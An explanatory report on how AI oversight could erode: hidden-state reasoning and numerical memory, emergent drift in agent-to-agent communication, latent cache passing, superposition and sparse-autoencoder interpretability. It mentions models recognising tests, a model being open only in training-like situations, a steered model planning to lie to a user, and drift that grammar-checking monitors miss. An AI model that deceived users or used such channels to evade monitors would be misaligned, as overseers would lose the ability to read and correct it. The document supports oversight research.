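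### Changes that could still come

All of these pressures act on systems that reason and keep notes in text. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how reasoning in text and other foundations of oversight might erode. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen and rates each for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The highest severity means that a channel for oversight would be badly compromised with no clear substitute.

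Some pressures were already visible then, such as models' growing ability to recognise tests, but others had not yet emerged. AISI singles out architectures that reason in hidden internal states, which would remove much of the text that monitors now read. The experts disagreed about whether such architectures would become dominant.

Memory is a less familiar risk. Current agents store what they learn and pass it on as text, but future ones might store it as lists of numbers or keep updating their own parameters between sessions. Numerical memory would let a model carry a plan from one session to the next without writing it down, whereas models now need text to connect separate periods of hidden reasoning.

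Both changes would be design choices, although a developer might feel pressure to make them if they improved performance. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, considers the general rise in capabilities the dominant problem but thinks many of the more acute risks may be easier to prevent. The report recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, preserve text-based reasoning and memory where they can, and forecast whether the properties their safety claims depend on will last.

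Many of the experts also thought training models to support oversight could become a central safeguard as models need written reasoning less. They disagreed about whether the training would work in real use, because a model might learn to be open only in situations that resemble training.

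## Do agents that talk to each other drift away from human language?

Agents that talk to each other drift away from human language when they are trained together and rewarded only for their joint success. Researchers have shown this many times in small networks, including some that wrote good English at the start. Most language-model agents still send each other ordinary text, and there is little evidence yet on whether more capable ones would drift further. Developers could also remove the text deliberately, and some are experimenting with agents that exchange internal activity instead.

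### Many codes, one reward

The standard experiment is a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had two neural networks play it with photographs:

1. Both networks see the same two pictures, but only the sender knows which one is the target.
2. The sender chooses one symbol from a fixed list. The symbols have no meaning at the start.
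3. The receiver sees the symbol and picks a picture.
4. If it picks the target, both networks get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.
5. Training makes both networks more likely to repeat choices that earned a reward.

Suppose the possible targets are a cat, a car and an apple, and the symbols are the English words for them. The agents always win if they use a code that gives each object its own word. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such codes, and the agents earn the same reward with any of them, but only one matches English. With ten objects and ten words, there are 3,628,800 winning codes, and only one matches English.

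The networks in the main experiments won at least 99% of their games, which used pictures of 463 kinds of object. Some senders did this with only two symbols, which roughly separated living things from non-living ones. Two symbols can be enough because the sender sees both pictures, so a symbol might mean something like "the more animal-like of the two".

The code became easier to read when the sender spent half its training labelling pictures with their ordinary names. When the target was something it had learned to name, the sender used the right name 47% of the time. People who took the receiver's place on new pictures, most of which showed things the sender had no word for, chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, all ten people who saw the word "dolphin" correctly picked a picture of the sea.

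### Tight limits and long messages

Other researchers had reported that readable languages emerged from such games without human examples. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found that this depended on tight limits. In their game, one agent sees an object that has one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes. The other agent has to find out two of these properties by asking two questions, each a single symbol.

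| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Can the answering agent remember the first round? | Both properties right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All three pairs of agents got every training object right. With 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, as in a codebook. With 12 symbols, its second answer made sense only when combined with its first. Only the agents with the tightest limits used symbols that a person could look up one at a time. The questioning agent used "Y" to ask for the shape and "X" to ask for the colour. The answer "1" meant a triangle after "Y" and blue after "X".

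More symbols and more memory therefore made the code harder to read. The readable code also worked best on new objects, but the reward depended only on the training objects, so training did not favour it.

Invented codes needn't be efficient either. In human languages, common words tend to be short. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, trained networks to communicate about 1,000 items, some far more common than others, and found that the most common items got the longest messages. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and training didn't penalize length. Adding a penalty restored the human pattern, but the symbols in the messages remained arbitrary.

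### Bigger games and larger groups

The readable code in Kottur and colleagues' game worked best with new objects, so harder and more varied games might favour readable codes. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) tested part of this idea with up to 1,024 candidate pictures per game and up to 50 sender-receiver pairs.

Harder games produced more useful codes. When choosing among 1,024 unfamiliar pictures, networks trained with 64 candidates were right 87% of the time, and those trained with 1,024 were right 96%. New listeners could also learn more about a picture, such as whose face it showed, from the codes that harder games produced.

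But these codes still depended on the pictures used in training. When the best-trained networks switched from general photographs to celebrity faces without further training, their average accuracy fell from 96% to 37%. Two pairs that had been almost equally accurate on the original photographs scored 28% and 68% on the faces, so they had probably developed quite different codes. The study didn't test whether people could read any of the codes.

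Larger groups of simulated agents gave no consistent benefit, although larger groups of people tend to develop more systematic languages. One reason may be that the agents were too alike. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) reports the same mismatch between simulated and human groups, but found that larger groups gave some benefit when the agents differed from one another.

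### The bots that Facebook "shut down"

Agents that begin with readable human language can drift away from it. In the most famous example, *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people and then practised to win more points. When the researchers let both agents learn during practice, the messages moved away from English. One message that Gizmodo reprinted begins "balls have zero to me to me to me".

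Facebook's engineers changed the experiment because, as Mike Lewis told a reporter, "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". The Independent also reports that fear was not the reason, contrary to headlines that summer claiming that frightened engineers had shut the experiment down. Facebook's *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate* had described both the drift and the solution in June, before those headlines appeared.

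The solution was to let only one agent learn during practice, while its partner stayed fixed as a model of human negotiators. The learning agent was also trained on the human dialogues for one update after every four from practice. The agent's English stayed good enough that most people didn't realise they were talking to a machine.

It still adapted to its practice partner in a way that didn't carry over to people. Practice raised its average score against the fixed model from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because fewer of those negotiations ended in a deal. The drop is probably due more to harder bargaining than to stranger language.

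Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, compared the odd messages to shorthand, where saying "the" five times might mean five copies of an item. That could explain some of the repetition, but he gave it as an illustration and didn't translate the actual messages.

### What drift gains the agents

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured both the drift and its benefit. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both agents were rewarded only for the German translation. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one, up to a maximum of 100.

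| Training on the joint task | English in the middle | German at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, rewarded for the German alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for plausible English | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Both learn, with rewards for plausible English and for matching a picture | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Letting the agents drift improved the German by only about two points over leaving the first agent alone, and the agents that kept to English did better still. So good performance in this game didn't require drift. The agents had found a poor code that earned some reward, and the extra constraints led them to a better one.

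The full reward for the first agent was

reward = log *p*(German | message) + *a* × log *p*(message) + *b* × log *p*(picture | message)

The first term is higher when the second agent gives the correct German a higher probability. The second is higher when a separate language model rates the message as more probable English. The third is higher when the message better fits a picture of the scene. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much the last two terms count.

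The picture matters because a message can be good English and still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues imagine agents that use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. In their experiment, one pair trained on the German alone used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where a human translator had written "child". No such swaps appeared with the picture term.

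### Fluent, true and still misleading

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. The first affects the form of the language, as when an agent keeps repeating "camping". The second affects the meaning, as when an agent calls the ground a "tree". In the third, pragmatic drift, a message is fluent and true, but the agents understand more from it than a person would.

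In one game, the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess between them, but the trained listener picked the right one. The speaker and listener networks had apparently learned to associate the sentence with something else, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture.

The gap between a trained listener's accuracy and a person's roughly measures how far the agents' language has drifted from human language. The table shows results on the harder pairs of pictures.

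| Speaker | Accuracy of its trained listener | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Invents its own code | 98% | 50% |
| Writes ordinary captions, with no training in the game | 77% | 78% |
| Starts from captions and then learns from the game's reward | 82% | 62% |
| Same, with a penalty for departing from the original model | 79% | 69% |
| Learns only to choose among captions from an unchanged model | 83% | 86% |

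The penalty grows as the speaker's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. The penalty helped, but people still understood the resulting messages less well than the original captions. Leaving the captioning model unchanged worked better, because training could then change only which of its captions was chosen.

Even that doesn't rule out pragmatic drift. In another test, the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target, so every message was good English and true. When training could also change how both networks processed images, the listener's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%. A monitor that checked only grammar and truth would not have detected the drift. The effect is similar to steganography, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment.

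Another remedy is to give the speaker a listener that can't adapt to it, much as Facebook did. Training with a fixed listener raised people's accuracy from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the penalty, but lowered it slightly for one of the other three speakers.

### Language models that work in teams

Language models know far more English than any of these networks did, and developers usually want them to keep using it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls invented codes "typically undesirable" in language-model systems and describes training agents to send structured messages in natural language.

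Agents also have a practical reason to keep to natural language. An invented code works only for the partners and tasks that shaped it, as *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) points out, so it's little use to agents from different companies that have never worked together. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents to produce and interpret human descriptions of what they observed. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), this training made them better at working with new partners and people than agents that had invented their own codes.

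The risk of drift is greater when the same agents train together as a team. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a partner that isn't learning learns to act independently, and that agents learn to cooperate only when they all train at once. If so, developers who want a cooperative team can't prevent drift by keeping one partner fixed, as Facebook did. They would have to rely on other constraints, such as a penalty for diverging from the original model.

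*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that messages between agents won't automatically stay readable when training optimises them for joint performance. But its main evidence for drift from natural language is Lee and colleagues' translation game, which used networks far smaller than today's models. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues had modern models that handle both images and text play signalling games. They found that the models can develop effective protocols that people and outside models struggle to interpret. The games don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

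Greater capability could also let agents send fewer messages. An agent that reasons well can often work out what its partner would have told it, and *Large Language Models over Networks* treats this as an opportunity to communicate less. Even if the remaining messages were in perfect English, a supervisor would have less to read, as with Astra's shorter chains of thought.

### Protocols that people design

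Not every unusual message format is a sign of drift. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes a program that turns each agent's observations into messages, then revises it to help the agents work out the overall situation. The messages may look cryptic, but anyone who has the program can see how it produces them, whereas a code that emerges from rewards has no such program to consult.

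Designers can also check whether agents still agree on what words mean. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests agents on the same events and, when they need to agree, restricts them to the terms they applied in the same way. This restriction reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% among fine-tuned language models. Repeating the tests can detect later drift.

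But the test measures agreement between agents. Two agents that both say "punk" for "child" agree perfectly, so the test could fail to detect the changed meaning unless a person, or a model that hasn't trained with them, also takes it.

### Passing activity instead of text

Communicating in text is slow because one agent has to write each message token by token and the next has to read it from the beginning. The messages also leave out most of what the first agent computed. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys 18 methods that pass numbers from inside the network instead of text.

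*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes several ways for agents to communicate without text. One passes a weighted average of the vectors that stand for words, so the sender doesn't have to choose a single word. Another copies the sender's activations at its last token into the receiver. Many of the newer methods pass the KV cache, which stores numbers called keys and values for every token at each layer so that the model doesn't have to compute them again.

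*Agent Primitives* (2026) explains how a cache can replace a written message:

1. The first agent works on the task, and its layers fill its cache.
2. The software joins this cache, layer by layer, to the cache that holds the second agent's instructions.
3. It renumbers the positions so that the two form one continuous sequence.
4. The second agent carries on from there, as if it had already processed the first agent's text.

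This simple version works only if both agents run on the same model. The cache can hold far more information than a text message. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a model with 100 layers that keeps 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per layer would pass on 204,800 numbers for each token.

The benefits are large enough to tempt developers. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that exchanging caches instead of text consistently improves accuracy in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming, without extra training. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) use a small trained network called an adapter to translate and compress the cache for agents with different contexts. This method was 8.5 times faster than text in early experiments and improved two measures of answer quality by 7.5% and 23%.

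How much a supervisor loses depends on what the first agent writes before the handoff. If it reasons in text and someone keeps a record, people can still read that reasoning and lose only the message it would have sent. Joining the caches does not by itself allow a longer chain of unwritten steps, because the second agent's layers draw on the matching layers of the first, so results still pass only from lower layers to higher ones.

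The loss is greater when the first agent also reasons without text. LatentMAS, one of the methods in the survey, passes on a cache that includes such reasoning, so several agents could continue a chain of thought without writing any of it down. When agents use a trained adapter, training also determines what its compressed numbers represent. Nobody could measure drift in those numbers the way Lee and colleagues measured it in their translators' messages, because there is no English version to compare them with.

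## Does packing more concepts into a network make its insides harder to read?

Packing more concepts into a network does make its insides harder to read, but a larger network isn't automatically more crowded. A larger network that knows more has more concepts to store, but its extra width lets it keep them further apart. In two OpenAI studies of ordinary models, the larger models were harder to read than the smaller ones. This may be because larger models have so many concepts, including rare ones that the tools miss, rather than because the concepts overlap more. The evidence covers size and pretraining, but not the effects of reinforcement learning or longer thinking.

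### Five concepts in two dimensions

A feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that stands for one property or concept. Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. If "further right" means a text is in French and "further up" means it is about cooking, the two features are at right angles and we can read each one separately. A third feature would have to overlap with at least one of them. Superposition means storing extra features despite this overlap.

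Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out when small networks do this. Their network squeezes a list of *n* feature values, *x*, into *m* numbers, *h*, and then tries to rebuild the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*) = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction for one feature. Multiplying *h* by *Wᵀ* measures how far *h* points along each direction, adding *b* shifts the results, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training makes *x*′ as close to *x* as possible, with more weight on errors in important features.

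With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on sparsity, which is how rarely the features are active. When they were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were active rarely enough, it kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for corners that aren't neighbours. If one feature is active at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative *b* removes the two false readings of 0.31. Slightly longer directions offset what *b* subtracts from the true reading.

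This can fail when two features are active at once. Suppose the corners are numbered 1 to 5 and features 1 and 3 are active. Each of them reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the correction, only feature 2 is left, even though it wasn't active. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 2% of examples. The network gains more from storing three extra features than it loses from the occasional error.

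Superposition also makes individual neurons misleading. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activity is a single number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who saw only that the neuron was active couldn't tell which of these it was responding to.

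### What extra width does

A real network has thousands of dimensions, where directions have much more room. Take two random directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions. The squares of the first one's components along *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/*d*, and the second direction might as well be one of those axes. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√*d*. If *k* other features are active at strength 1, some of their overlaps are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. The total interference is about

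√(*k* / *d*)

A true feature reads about 1, so the last column of this table can be read as noise relative to the signal.

| Width (*d*) | Features active at once (*k*) | Typical overlap between two features | Total interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Making the network a hundred times as wide cuts the noise to a tenth. But if a hundred times as many features are also active at once, the noise stays the same.

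The width a network needs depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many it stores. Elhage and colleagues draw on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. The width needed grows roughly in proportion to *k* × log(*n* / *k*), where *k* is the number of features active at once and *n* is the number stored. With 25 features active at once, increasing the number stored from one million to 100 million requires only about 43% more width. With one million stored, increasing the number active from 25 to 50 requires about 87% more.

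Whether a more capable model is more crowded therefore depends on how often its extra features are active. If they are active as often as the old ones, *k* rises in proportion to *n*, and the noise rises unless the width increases to match. If they mostly represent obscure facts that rarely come up, the network can store a huge number of them with little extra noise. In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, where features were plentiful and equally common, doubling the width doubled the number of learned features, so the crowding stayed the same. *Toy Models of Superposition* leaves open whether superposition would disappear, stay constant or increase with scale.

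Less noise doesn't necessarily make a network easier for a person to understand. Even if a model had 100 million cleanly separated features, someone would still have to identify each one.

### Overlap in real language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for this crowding in real models. They first built a small network similar to Elhage and colleagues', in which they could control the amount of superposition. With weak superposition, the network represented the most common features in directions that didn't overlap and dropped most of the others. With strong superposition, it represented all of them in overlapping directions. The average squared overlap then fell in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the width, and so did the network's loss over a wide range of conditions. The loss was also roughly proportional to the number of features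 active at once. Both results fit the formula above, since the square of √(*k* / *d*) is *k* / *d*.

They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model has an output direction for every token in its vocabulary, and the average squared overlap between these directions also fell roughly as 1/*m*. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/*m*^0.91, close to the theory's predicted exponent of 1.

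In this respect, larger models were less crowded. But Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features, and a larger model doesn't need a larger vocabulary. If a model has roughly the same number of tokens and more room for them, the tokens will overlap less. The number of concepts in the middle of the network may grow as the model learns more, and this measurement doesn't show whether those concepts have become more or less crowded.

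The trend may not keep making networks easier to read, for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues point out that models between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers, which gives each layer no extra room. Second, they found that among small networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss, and they suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller language models match larger ones. A developer who did this would get a more capable model for its size by packing its concepts more tightly.

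### Unpacking the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity at one place in the network.
2. The autoencoder's first layer converts each record into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of which are zero.
3. Its second layer multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, to rebuild the original record.
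4. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the record accurately from few features.

In the standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

where *x* is the recorded activity, *x̂* is the rebuilt version, *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, and *λ* sets the penalty for using features. People or AI models can then look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label. The full set of features is called a dictionary.

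Bricken and colleagues tried this on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion records of the model's activity, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They found the typical feature interpretable, and concluded that the features were a better unit than neurons for understanding the model. But a one-layer model is tiny, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that people used.

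*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that it could. The researchers trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's public models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as text, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers strengthened a feature for secrecy, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. The features could therefore affect what the model did as well as describe its activity.

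### What the dictionaries missed

The larger dictionaries had a growing problem with dead features, which never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | About 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | About 12 million |

The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one, but had only a little over four times as many live features.

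The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The missing concepts tended to be rare. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to contain a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reached roughly one divided by the number of live features. By that rule, finding a dedicated feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features, over 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had.

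This rule links the problem to capability. Better pretraining presumably teaches a model more rare facts and distinctions, which a dictionary of fixed size is most likely to lack features for. A missing feature for a London borough might not matter to a supervisor, but the dictionary could also lack one for an unusual way of cheating. The information isn't always lost, though, because several common features can together represent a rare concept. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

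It isn't clear how many features a complete dictionary would have. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Some of the features a larger dictionary adds therefore give finer detail about familiar concepts, while others, such as a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

Even with up to 300 or so features active on a typical token, the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet had.

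A dictionary for one layer also can't fully capture a feature that the network spreads over several layers. Templeton and colleagues suspected that this spreading gets worse as models grow. Their guess matters because models have recently grown partly by adding layers.

### Do larger models need larger dictionaries?

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested the effect of model size more directly. They trained autoencoders on OpenAI models of different sizes, all with GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. With 32 features allowed per token, the larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Enlarging the dictionary also reduced the error more slowly for the larger models.

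Because the models shared so much, size is a more convincing explanation here than in comparisons between different companies' models. But the limit of 32 features may have made larger models look worse. If a larger model uses more features at once, 32 features will leave out more of its activity, even if each feature is just as easy to find. Researchers could raise the limit, though people would have to read more features per token. The study measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activity, which is only a rough guide to how well a person would understand it.

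Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the features were dead, compared with 65% in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. Gao and colleagues achieved the lower rate partly by starting the autoencoder's two layers with matching weights and partly by training dead features to account for what the live ones missed.

They then replaced the activity in one layer of GPT-4 with the dictionary's version. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from the replacement with the damage from wiping out the layer's activity altogether. That measure makes the dictionary look better than it is because wiping out a layer is so destructive.

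A larger dictionary would recover some of this, but perhaps not all. The error curves fitted the data much better when Gao and colleagues allowed for some error that no increase in size would remove. They suggest that part of the activity may have a different structure, or may be noise. If some of a model's computation doesn't consist of sparse features, a dictionary of any size would miss it.

Dead features, by contrast, look like a fault in the training method. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95% across models of language, images, proteins and genes. With the best settings, the dictionaries for every language model in the study had no dead features, while those for many protein and image models still had mostly dead ones. The share also varied within one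 protein model, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. This suggests that feature death depends on the pattern of activity in a layer, and there's no sign that more capable language models must produce more dead features.

Rare concepts are a harder problem, because the autoencoder needs to see examples of them. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if each feature takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Reusing the same data is easier, but *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats repeated data as less and less valuable, and models the variety of the data separately from the total amount of training. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, showing the autoencoder that token ten times adds no variety.

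### Explaining one neuron at a time

The other comparison of model sizes was of single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity and write a short explanation of what activated the neuron. A model then received only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activity on other text. The explanation's score measured how closely the prediction matched the real activity. OpenAI published explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model.

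According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary by a university research group, scores "plummet" as the model under study gets larger. A larger explainer produced better explanations, but the improvement was slow, and OpenAI found that even GPT-4 did worse than people. So in this experiment, stronger explainers gave limited help with a problem that grew quickly. (Much stronger explainers and newer tools that describe activity in words could change the balance.)

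A layer can contain understandable concepts even when most of its neurons have low explanation scores. In one layer, the average neuron scored 0.147. When Bills and colleagues searched for combinations of neurons, called directions, that were easy to explain, the average was 0.718. The search picked out the best directions, so the typical feature would presumably score lower.

The falling scores could therefore mean that larger models spread their concepts over more neurons, as superposition would predict. They could also mean that the concepts themselves are subtler or less like human ones, regardless of how tightly the network packs them. Scores for single neurons can't distinguish these possibilities.

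The scoring method is also too generous to vague explanations. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored high because it included all the right cases, even though it also included many wrong ones. They found that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific, so high scores for a very large dictionary need extra caution.

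### Could developers build a network without the crowding?

Developers could try to prevent superposition during training instead of untangling it afterwards. One way is to allow very few neurons to be active at once. Bricken and colleagues tried the extreme case, in which only one neuron is active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to more than one concept.

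They explain the result with a single neuron that can only be on or off. In their example, a text is equally likely to be in any of four situations, A, B, C or D, and a different token comes next in each.

- If the neuron is on only in situation A, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

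The second neuron is harder for a person to interpret, but it gives better predictions, so training favours it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce a language model in which every neuron has one clear meaning.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the network's connections instead. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights (the parameters that connect parts of a network) to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could draw on only a few others, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept widely.

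To measure readability, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without ruining its performance on each of 20 simple coding tasks. What remained is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit that decides whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark had nine connections. One neuron in it detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded which kind it was, and a later part of the network copied that information to the end of the text.

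A second circuit counted how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and they could make the model choose the wrong closing bracket by lengthening the list. Predicting a new mistake in this way is better evidence of understanding than attaching a plausible label to a neuron. Longer lists also caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

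In these experiments, widening a model without changing its number of nonzero weights made it both better at predicting text and easier to read. Removing more connections from a model of fixed size made it easier to read but less capable. A wider network can use the extra room to separate its concepts, if training rewards that separation.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They don't expect the method to produce a readable frontier model. Harder tasks also gave messier circuits, and the researchers could only partly explain how a model kept track of a variable's type. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day's work. They warn that a capable model's complex behaviour would produce enormous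 circuits and might not have a simple description.

Later work supports the basic result in small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can play a different role in each of several circuits, so understanding individual weights isn't the same as understanding the whole model. The ordinary models in the comparison were also small, and one had only 70 million parameters.

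Some capable models already have a kind of sparsity that takes less computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each token, so it can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues predicted from their theory that such models would have less superposition, because a rare concept can have its own neurons without using computation on every token. They did not test this prediction on large models.

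Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, along with small "bridges" that convert one model's activity into the other's at each layer. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and converted that change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar test on a different coding task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers. For larger systems, the researchers suggest training a bridged model on just one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far less work than explaining everything the system does.

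## Do stronger models use concepts that people can understand?

Stronger models use many concepts that people already have, and some that even experts need to learn. There is little evidence that these concepts get easier to understand as models improve. In a large test with human judges, vision models were no easier to understand when they were larger or trained on more data. In chess and mathematics, where AI has surpassed the best people, experts have learned some of its ideas. This takes them a lot of work, though part of the difficulty with proofs is that they are badly written.

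### Olah's curve

Untangling a network's overlapping concepts won't help much if people can't understand the separate concepts. Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the insides of neural networks, expected people's ability to understand them to depend on how strong the model is. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), but warned that the account was Hubinger's own interpretation. The idea is sketched as a curve with four parts and is not plotted from measurements.

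| Strength of the model | Olah's reason | What we should see if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as a linear regression | Each number has a plain meaning | People can read the model directly |
| Middling | The model has too little capacity for the concepts it needs, so it relies on confused ones | Models get harder to read as they grow |
| Strong, up to about human level | The model has room for crisp concepts like those people use | Models get easier to read as they improve |
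| Beyond human level | The concepts are still crisp, but alien | Models get harder to read again, even if the tools separate every concept cleanly |

Olah's example for the third part was that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. Hubinger suspected that the final fall in interpretability would affect only unaided human readers.

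"Human level" has to refer to a particular subject, because one model can be superhuman at chess and mediocre at something else. The same model could have familiar concepts for one task and unfamiliar ones for another.

### Guessing what a unit responds to

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger vision models are easier to interpret. It compared nine image classifiers, the oldest of which was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. The largest had 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, and two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

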